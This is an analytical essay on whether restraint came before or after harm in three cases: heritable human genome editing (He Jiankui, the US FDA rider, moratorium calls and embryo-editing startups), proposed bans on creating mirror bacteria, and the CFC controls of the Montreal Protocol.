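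That month, a new World Health Organization committee instead proposed an international registry of studies involving human genome editing and asked journals to refuse papers on unregistered work. A registry could help with verification, which voluntary calls had lacked, but a scientist willing to forge an ethics certificate might also leave an experiment off the register. No global moratorium followed, and six years later other groups were still asking for one.

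### Whether the norm failed or held

The norm arguably failed, since scientists had warned against heritable editing for more than three years and He Jiankui did it anyway. The Los Angeles Times (2019) treated the call in *Nature* as an admission that the earlier warnings had not been clear or emphatic enough. The 2015 summit had set up no inspections or penalties, so he could work in secret until the twins had been born. An unpublished manuscript about the experiment listed ten authors, so he did not work alone. Doudna doubted that he had understood what would happen to him, and he had apparently expected a much warmer reception.

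Those who think the norm held can point out that scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and that the man who performed it lost his job and was imprisoned. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the punishments "definitely a deterrent to similar misconduct in China". In May 2025 the Stanford law professor Henry Greely told a meeting of regulators that no public work had come close to human use since, though some might be going on in secret. Foong summarised his talk in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* and added that China had changed its law after the experiment was announced.

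The evidence for deterrence is limited. Wei spoke just after the verdict, and there may have been no known births since then as much because the technology is immature as because scientists fear prison. Condemnation alone did not discourage everyone. In June 2019, after He Jiankui had lost his job but before his trial, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos. According to Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing*, he first chose the same gene as He Jiankui, then switched to one linked to inherited deafness.

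The prison sentence is also poor evidence for the strength of a voluntary norm, because the court convicted He Jiankui of an existing offence and prosecutors relied on Chinese regulations as well as ethical principles. The norm's main purpose was to prevent such births, and it failed. It did help make the experiment a scandal when it might otherwise have been seen as a triumph, and that may have encouraged governments to act.

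### Laws that already forbid it

In 2015, before He Jiankui's work became public, the Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* counted more than 40 countries that prohibited heritable editing. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and biomedicine, forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. Britain allows laboratory research under licence, but scientists must destroy the embryos within 14 days and may not transfer them to a woman.

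The United States blocks clinical use through a budget measure that President Obama signed on 18 December 2015, two weeks after the Washington summit ended. *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) explains that the measure is a rider, an amendment with little connection to the main purpose of its bill. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product in people needs an exemption from the FDA. The rider forbids the agency to spend money reviewing applications for research in which scientists create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable change. Later versions require the agency to treat any such application as if it had never been received, so a trial cannot begin by default when the FDA does not respond.

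The rider expires with the spending law that contains it, so Congress must keep renewing it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left it out of the next year's bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he changed his mind after hearing from colleagues and came to see the rider as a safeguard until other committees could write a proper policy. Nita Lowey, another Democrat, complained that it was a "blanket denial" regardless of an application's merits, but she accepted it too. Congress has continued to rely on this stopgap, and FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* found it again in the appropriations text for fiscal year 2027.

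No US federal law explicitly forbids scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory, although the government restricts funding for it. The rider can therefore stop a company from running an authorised trial, but it does not stop it from preparing for one. Greely also questioned whether an edited embryo fits the legal definition of a drug, on which the FDA's authority depends.

The American rider has also largely prevented the use of a different treatment, mitochondrial replacement, since 2016, although the Napa group had deliberately set that treatment aside because it raised different issues. Mitochondrial replacement uses a donor's healthy mitochondria, small structures that supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, to spare a child from inherited disease. The British Parliament approved it in 2015.

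### The ten-year call and the companies

On 21 May 2025, representatives of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance had supported the broader appeal of 2015. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* described the new call as extending an earlier moratorium, but that moratorium had only ever been proposed.

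Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, justified the ten-year length by saying that scientists lacked the tools to make the procedure safe and would not have them for at least a decade. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the groups urged governments to strengthen legal bans and restrict access to the necessary equipment and materials. They also wanted to deny patents and funding to people who pursued the work. Unlike earlier appeals to conscience, these measures would make heritable editing harder to carry out and less profitable. But BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. The call's sponsors also represent developers of somatic therapies, who would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public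 against all gene editing.

In 2025 reporters identified three American startups that hoped to edit embryos for use in pregnancies: Preventive in San Francisco, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. In November the three organisations that had called for the moratorium responded to news of such ventures by reaffirming their position. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* added a requirement for safety data from several generations of non-human primates. Monkeys take years to reach breeding age, so gathering that evidence could take longer than the moratorium.

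Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict". She then started Origin Genomics in New York. Its scientists test which editing tools might correct disease mutations in stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie told NPR, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that she hoped to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rider. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the company. She also says Origin has no interest in enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts the companies are honest about this and thinks their real business is improving babies.

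In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University made precise changes in early human embryos using base editing, which alters individual letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Moran, in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*, reports that this avoided the chromosome damage that conventional CRISPR cuts cause. The work gave the companies a stronger technical argument, and Tie has cited it as evidence that precise embryo editing is within reach.

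Better precision weakens one objection to heritable editing, but researchers cannot learn from it how an edited child would develop. Greely has warned that people died in some first human trials of other treatments even though earlier tests had shown no sign of danger. Opinion has also shifted, and TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* mentions a European survey, published in July 2026, in which supporters of embryo editing outnumbered opponents. That is still some way short of the broad consensus the 2015 summit required.

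### Displacement, treatment and embryo screening

Opponents of a moratorium argue that it would mainly affect people who already follow rules. Doudna said in 2019 that a moratorium would do little to stop scientists from making heritable edits (Advisory Board, 2019). A ban in some countries could also push the work to others. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who signed the 2015 appeal, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", with clinics opening wherever the rules were loosest.

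Supporters of a moratorium share this fear but draw the opposite conclusion. The three organisations want governments to cooperate against medical tourism, which would require many more countries to adopt and enforce bans. Events so far partly support each side. He Jiankui hid his work in a country whose regulations forbade it, so prohibition does not guarantee compliance. But a clinic needs customers, which makes it harder to hide than a single experiment, and Tie's wish to change American law suggests that companies greatly value access to a legal market.

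The other main objection is that a moratorium would deny treatment to families with serious inherited diseases. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while somatic gene therapies often cost millions per patient. Tie argues that if the technology can be made safe, refusing to pursue the research would be unethical.

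Most of these families can already have healthy children without editing, and Greely describes the people who would need it as "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and can then test the embryos and transfer one without the disease. If one copy of a faulty gene is enough to cause the disease and one parent carries a single copy, half of the embryos should escape it on average. If the disease requires two faulty copies and each parent carries one, three-quarters should escape it. Screening cannot help when both parents have two faulty copies, because every embryo will inherit the disease, but such couples are very rare.

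Screening is harder on couples than these odds suggest, because many eggs never become usable embryos. Ian Watts, a Californian engineer, carries a variant that causes Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, a disorder that impairs movement. He and his partner got eight embryos with normal chromosomes from three rounds of IVF, but only three lacked the variant, and the couple want three or four children. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin and donated embryos to it, obtained one embryo without the mutation that causes cancer in Nicole's family, then lost the pregnancy.

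Editing might give couples like these more embryos to choose from, but they would still have to go through IVF, and each child would face the risks of a new procedure. The case for editing is therefore strongest for the few couples who cannot have an unaffected embryo. For the others, a moratorium mostly means more rounds of IVF or fewer children than they hoped for, which is a real harm but a smaller one than having no way to prevent the disease.

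### The four dates

Nobody has confirmed a physical injury from heritable editing. He Jiankui says the three children are healthy, but no independent doctor has publicly verified this. The tighter rules that followed responded to a breach of medical ethics that became public in 2018, and aimed to prevent injuries before any had been confirmed. European governments had agreed to forbid heritable changes before CRISPR editing existed, so some of the restraint predates the warnings about it.

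| | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|
| Credible warning | March 2015 for CRISPR, in *Nature*, and *Science*; more general concerns date from before 1997 |
| Harm publicly visible | No confirmed injury; the births and the ethical breach became public in November 2018 |
| Attribution | None for injury to a child; laboratory work has linked conventional CRISPR cuts to chromosome damage |
| Restraint | 1997 for the Oviedo Convention; March to December 2015 for the voluntary norm; 18 December 2015 for the US rider; after November 2018 for China's change of law |

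## Mirror bacteria: restraint before the organism can be built

Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, whereas laboratories already had CRISPR when scientists first called for a pause on heritable genome editing in 2015. In December 2024, a group of scientists asked that nobody try to develop the capability, which they thought was at least ten years away. A few researchers had begun early work towards it, so they had a little to give up. In July 2026, the US government barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

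### What a mirror organism would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Someone would have to make it, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), no one has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce.

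Biological molecules recognise one another largely by shape, so a mirror molecule often fails to fit. Humans can taste left-handed glucose, the mirror form of ordinary glucose, but cannot metabolise it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that for the same reason a mirror bacterium could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or leaks in the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it barely responded to a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might keep multiplying until it killed its host. A mirror bacterium might also not need the adaptations that many pathogens use to infect a particular host, so it could infect an unusually wide range of species.

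Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the predators might be unable to consume it. A mirror bacterium would have less food than ordinary bacteria, because many nutrients are chiral too. But some nutrients have no handedness, and having few enemies might make up for having less food. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

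### The December 2024 warning

*Science* published the warning alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil, and two were Nobel laureates. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had hoped to create them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the dangers, according to a Guardian report that GMWatch reproduced. George Church, who had objected to the 2019 proposal for a moratorium on heritable editing, signed this warning. Scientists who argue against their own projects have little professional reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes the warning more credible.

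"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted and that funders make clear they would not support it. It also called for preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks. The paper proposed no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, and supported continuing most work on ordinary synthetic cells. It left room to reconsider if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 summit on gene editing required, this condition has no deadline, and nobody has been appointed to decide whether it has been met.

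Adamala and colleagues opposed creating any mirror organism, however well its makers planned to contain it. They rejected the kind of compromise that scientists reached at Asilomar in 1975, which relied on weakened bacteria and secure laboratories. Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories, and a bacterium that depended on a nutrient found only in the laboratory might evolve to do without it. Even if such safeguards worked, someone else could later make a version without them.

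They estimated that the capability was "likely at least a decade away" and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. Experts whom the British government consulted in January 2025 thought it was at least decades away, though they could not rule out a sudden breakthrough. Vaughn Cooper, another signatory, and his colleagues thought scientists with enough money and staff could do it within a decade, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. These estimates depend heavily on how much effort people put into the work, so restraint could itself lengthen the time available.

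### Responses in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal at the Asilomar anniversary meeting, declaring that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Particle News reported that more than 150 experts discussed the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. Further meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies. The most recent international conference was in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

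By then the researchers involved appeared to have stopped. The two signatories who wrote for Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in such cells had agreed not to proceed. Both statements come from people who had campaigned for this outcome, and nobody has inspected laboratories to confirm them. They are still useful evidence, because people in a small field are likely to know who else is working on mirror cells.

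Funders responded unevenly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the magazine he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium.

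United Nations bodies have issued warnings and proposals but no binding rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the World Health Organization warned that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. A month later the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", but rated those of mirror molecules as low. The board's *Mirror Life* urged governments to set up a forum that could define red lines well before anyone can cross them.

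Somewhat fewer groups reached this view independently than the number of meetings and statements suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that is drafting policy recommendations. The fund provides the group's secretariat, and six of the group's co-chairs and members signed the original warning. The group's membership is otherwise broad and includes several scientists from Chinese institutions. The fund's involvement does not make the warning wrong, but it does mean that outside criticism deserves particular attention.

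The US government has come closest to a binding rule. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This category mostly covers experiments that make pathogens more harmful or harder to treat, but the policy's footnotes add the creation of mirror organisms. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions that receive such money must also report each year any dangerous gain-of-function work they fund from other sources, which gives the government a limited means of verification.

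The policy leaves considerable gaps. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, it relies mainly on the government's power as a funder. Institutions that take no federal money need not comply, although refusing could affect their eligibility for funding later. The government acknowledged that it would need further legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. The policy also permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, except with certain foreign partners. It does not define a mirror organism or specify how close researchers may come to making one. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance, which could fill some of these gaps.

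No other binding restriction has followed. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 article in The Straits Times from the university that co-hosted the Singapore conference, notes that there is still no global prohibition and that many existing restrictions do not cover private funding.

### Where to draw the line

Some of the properties that make mirror organisms worrying also make mirror molecules useful in medicine. The body's enzymes can't easily break them down, so drugs made from them can last longer, and the immune system is less likely to react to them. Kidney patients on dialysis already take etelcalcetide, a drug for overactive parathyroid glands that is built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Researchers are also studying mirror versions of natural antimicrobial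 molecules as a way to slow the spread of antibiotic resistance.

Since the molecules cannot reproduce, almost everyone wants this research to continue. The disagreement is over the stages between a single molecule and a living cell. Adamala and colleagues would stop at complete genomes and complete sets of proteins. WHO reports that some scientists would stop earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. The experts in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA. This would allow short strands with medical uses, but they recognised that it could hamper data storage in long ones. The Straits Times article favours closer scrutiny at each step instead of a single line. Such scrutiny would be easier to adapt as the science changes but harder to enforce.

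How much a strict ban would hold back medicine depends on whether manufacturing mirror molecules requires whole mirror organisms. The British experts saw large-scale production as a key reason to create the organisms, because chemists cannot yet make some promising molecules in quantity. WHO says better chemical methods could meet medical needs, and Adamala and colleagues also think there are other ways to make the molecules. If they are right, the organism is unnecessary, and banning it would have little effect on medicine. If chemical methods stall, the ban would hold back medicine more than its supporters expect, though an organism that could escape and reproduce would still be a poor way to make drugs.

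### How speculative the danger is

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so every claim about how one would behave is an inference from experiments on molecules and from the biology of ordinary bacteria. Some immunologists think the 2024 warning overstated how much the immune system would miss. One of them, Dr Perrin, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system could respond and of the many drugs that might help. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. But according to slides from the National Academies workshop, the body might make antibodies against proteins on the surface of a mirror cell, and no one had run the experiments to find out.

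Mismatched molecules could also hinder the bacterium. Many bacteria cause disease by attaching to or entering their host's cells, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to do either. The British experts concluded that nobody knows whether this weakness would outweigh the bacterium's ability to evade the immune system. They also expected some existing antibiotics to work against an infection. WHO agrees that a few would, since not all antibiotics depend on handedness, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

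These objections show that catastrophe is uncertain, perhaps even unlikely, but they don't justify making a mirror bacterium to find out, because nobody could undo the experiment if the worst predictions were correct. Researchers can test part of the argument safely by studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues have proposed, and the results could strengthen or weaken the case for restraint. Some questions would remain, especially whether a mirror bacterium could outcompete natural ones in the wild, so even if the warning is wrong, researchers might never be able to show it.

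### Why restraint costs little

That mistake would do little harm, because no company sells a mirror organism and no patient depends on one. Federal funding for mirror life has also been limited, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The service identified two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells. The European Union and China have also shown interest, but the service could not verify how much they had spent.

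Governments have little to gain from defecting either. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm. A mirror bacterium would make a poor weapon because it could kill the attacker's own population and crops. Terrorists seeking to cause as much harm as possible might not care, which is why the signatories writing in Think Global Health think scientists' self-restraint is not enough.

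It is easier to give up something that nobody can yet make, so the agreement among scientists has not been seriously tested. Restraint may become harder as the tools improve. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. SpudCell was a step towards building cells from non-living parts, though it was not a mirror cell and was not truly alive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. If the work becomes cheap enough for a small private laboratory, funding rules will offer much less protection.

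### The four dates

The 2024 warning was the first thorough analysis, but the idea was much older. A 1992 letter to *Science* predicted that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and urged scientists to consider the matter in detail before they started (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks* to the National Academies workshop). Despite this credible warning, the National Science Foundation funded work on mirror cells in 2019, five years before the full assessment.

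| | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|
| Credible warning | 1992 in brief; December 2024 with a full analysis |
| Harm publicly visible | Has not occurred |
| Attribution | Has not occurred |
| Restraint | By 2025 among the scientists known to have pursued the goal; 20 July 2026 for US federal funding; no global ban |

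## The ozone layer: controls agreed before proof and tightened after it

Giving up mirror bacteria requires almost no sacrifice because nobody can make them, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam cushions when two chemists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the most important CFCs, and by 1992 industrial countries had committed to ending it. Governments signed the treaty before anyone had established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer that British scientists had reported over Antarctica in 1985. People often class the treaty as restraint after harm because the hole had been reported first.

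### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Nearly 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Only about three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere are ozone, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

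Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had put lead into petrol, helped to develop CFCs in the late 1920s as a safer refrigerant. They do not burn, poison people or corrode metal, and they were cheap to make. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalled in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that manufacturers tested CFCs thoroughly by the standards of the time, but nobody considered what they might do in the stratosphere.

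The stability that made CFCs safe to use also allows them to reach the ozone layer:

1. Most gases react with something or wash out in rain while they are still in the lower atmosphere. CFCs do neither, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light is much stronger there. It breaks the CFC molecules apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
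4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Halons, related compounds used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which destroys ozone in a similar way.

The process is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps extremely cold air there, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, ozone falls steeply for several weeks. The computer models of the early 1980s left out these cloud reactions, so they did not predict an ozone hole.

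### From the 1974 warning to the aerosol ban

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying the possible effects of emissions from NASA's rockets, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades. Scientists thought there was very little chlorine there, but Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, found a much larger source. In June 1974 they argued in *Nature* that CFCs were carrying chlorine into the stratosphere, and in December they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Their case was theoretical, since nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

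Congress responded with hearings before the end of the year, and in 1975 Americans started to boycott sprays that contained CFCs. A White House task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended regulation. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* explains that Congress dealt first with uses that had ready substitutes and postponed the harder ones. Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, argued that chemicals are "not innocent until proven guilty". A physician had made much the same case against leaded petrol in 1925, without lasting success.

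The American ban on CFC aerosols took effect in 1978. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, dates it to 1976, when federal agencies announced their plans. In a 2001 address to physicists, Benedick said consumers had caused the market for CFC sprays to collapse between 1976 and 1978, before any regulation. The ban therefore made permanent a change that many shoppers had already made. Canada and a few Nordic countries soon adopted bans of their own.

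In 1977 Congress also gave the EPA power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not need to prove that damage had occurred. This low standard mattered ten years later, when American companies had to consider what the courts might do if treaty negotiations failed.

The scientific case then weakened for a time. A 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was smaller than researchers had thought, and some members of Congress used it to argue against further controls. Meanwhile, companies were finding new uses for CFCs that the aerosol ban did not cover, in electronics, insulation and plastics.

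### The convention, the ozone hole and the protocol

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. In that treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not limit CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over the British station at Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They suspected chlorine from CFCs, but other scientists thought the cause might be natural. In 1986 an American-led expedition to Antarctica concluded that the chemistry of man-made compounds "probably plays an important role" in forming the ozone hole. Formal negotiations on controls began that December.

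About two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level, and finally to half by the end of the 1990s.

As the diplomats finished their work, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 through the Antarctic stratosphere to measure chlorine and ozone. Their first results, announced about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a review of all the measurements. It found that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole, and that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined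 by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986.

### Whether the treaty came before or after harm

Benedick told the Senate that the treaty was "preventive action on a global scale" against dangers that were still theoretical. He said that at the time of the negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease, and the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly. Benedick had an interest in presenting his treaty as an act of foresight, but the cautious wording of the 1986 expedition supports his main point, that the cause was still unproven.

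The ozone hole was discovered too late to explain the first controls or the start of work on a treaty, but it plausibly helped turn a convention about research into a protocol with binding limits. IISD's history describes governments as "spurred on" by the discovery and lists the American aerosol ban among the responses to it, but the ban came seven years before the *Nature* paper that reported the hole. UNEP had started work on a treaty four years before the paper, and governments had adopted the Vienna Convention two months before it, in March 1985. They had failed to agree on any limits by then, but did so within 28 months of the discovery.

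Dialogue Earth doubts that public alarm had much to do with the Montreal Protocol. In an American poll taken just after the signing, ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. Newspapers in four large countries had published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. But that count ends in the year the ozone hole was discovered, so it doesn't cover the public's reaction to the hole. Officials could also have taken the hole seriously without much pressure from voters. President Reagan wrote in his diary in June 1987 that fluorocarbons were "destroying the Ozone layer", nine months before a review established that they were.

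Benedick is right that the Montreal Protocol came before any known harm to people. It was meant to prevent skin cancer, cataracts and crop losses, and nobody had yet linked actual cases of these to ozone loss. Those who stress the hole are also right that the treaty followed damage to the atmosphere, since the hole was already visible, though still unexplained. The American petrol rule of 1973, by contrast, came after lead had already killed workers.

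The March 1988 review showed that ozone had been thinning over North America, Europe and Asia while the negotiators still believed it had not. They had therefore acted after the damage there began but before it was known.

### A threshold that nobody expected

The ozone hole appeared with little warning. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose slowly for decades, from a natural concentration of 0.6 parts per billion to over two, before anyone saw an effect on ozone. Spring ozone then collapsed, and the losses seem to have accelerated from 1979.

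The measurements could not establish Benedick's claim that the tripling of chlorine had "no impact whatsoever", because ozone varies with the season, the weather and the solar cycle, and a small early loss could have gone unnoticed. His broader point is still sound, since someone who relied on the Antarctic record in the mid-1970s would have concluded that rising chlorine was harmless.

By 1988 the chlorine concentration had reached about three parts per billion and was still rising. Holding it at that level would have made the Antarctic losses permanent. To reverse them, governments would have to bring chlorine back down to the threshold of about two parts per billion, the level of the early 1970s.

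Satellite data could have revealed the collapse sooner. Benedick told the Senate that American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their computers automatically rejected readings far below what the models predicted. He was a diplomat, not a member of the satellite teams, and in other accounts the software only flagged the readings for checking. The first public warning came from the British scientists at Halley Bay, who had hesitated to publish because the losses seemed too fantastic to be true.

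### Why the United States supported deep cuts

Disagreement within the US government nearly undid the American position in early 1987. The State Department and the EPA wanted strong controls and at one stage called for a 95% reduction. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments opposed them. They questioned the science and resisted the second cut of 30%. Some opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and were ridiculed when this became public.

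In May 1987 the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had initially doubted that regulation was wise, compared the costs and benefits of the proposed limits. It estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that the benefits would exceed the costs by about 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared to be worth its cost. These figures left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and benefits unrelated to health.

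The figures look more precise than they are. Any estimate of how many cancers a treaty will prevent depends on a forecast of ozone loss, and the forecasts changed each time scientists refined their models. But the ratio was so high that the first steps would have been worthwhile even if the council had overestimated the benefits tenfold. The second cut looked much less valuable, presumably because most of the projected deaths came from future growth in CFC use, which a freeze would prevent. The 1988 findings showed that the models had underestimated the damage, so the council probably undervalued the deeper cut.

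Reagan met his advisers on 18 June and wrote that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had approved every option the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive found no document explaining his decision. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who had pressed for a strong treaty. The Archive thinks the economic analysis must also have played a major role.

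American industry had its own reason to want an international agreement. The State Department expected that if the talks failed, the courts would make the EPA restrict CFCs under the 1977 law. American companies would then have faced limits that their foreign competitors did not. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls.

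### DuPont and the search for substitutes

A few companies dominated CFC production. DuPont had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, and the main European producers were ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. With so few factories, governments could measure and limit production much more easily than they could have policed millions of refrigerators.

The industry's concentration also gave each producer strong influence with its own government. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and company executives often served on its official delegations. During the negotiations, the Americans came across an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed deep cuts.

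American companies were more willing to find out whether CFCs were dangerous. Benedick recalled that Britain stopped funding its Antarctic ozone scientists in 1985, for what he considered political reasons. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association then paid for the work. Its members hoped to avoid controls but wanted the question settled so that they could plan. By contrast, the companies that paid for research on leaded petrol had also been able to control it.

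DuPont could be flexible because it had alternatives to CFCs. It identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Around the time of the signing, it applied for more than 20 patents on other alternatives. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market" for substitutes. After the scientific review that March, DuPont called for a complete phase-out and promised to stop making CFCs itself. It closed its last CFC plant in 1999.

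The dates only partly support Dialogue Earth's conclusion that technology came first and made political action possible. DuPont had a process for making HFC-134a seven years before the treaty, but this did not lead the company to give up CFCs. Customers had little reason to switch while CFCs were cheap and legal. The political scientist Karen Litfin described a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people would not accept regulation without the promise of substitutes.

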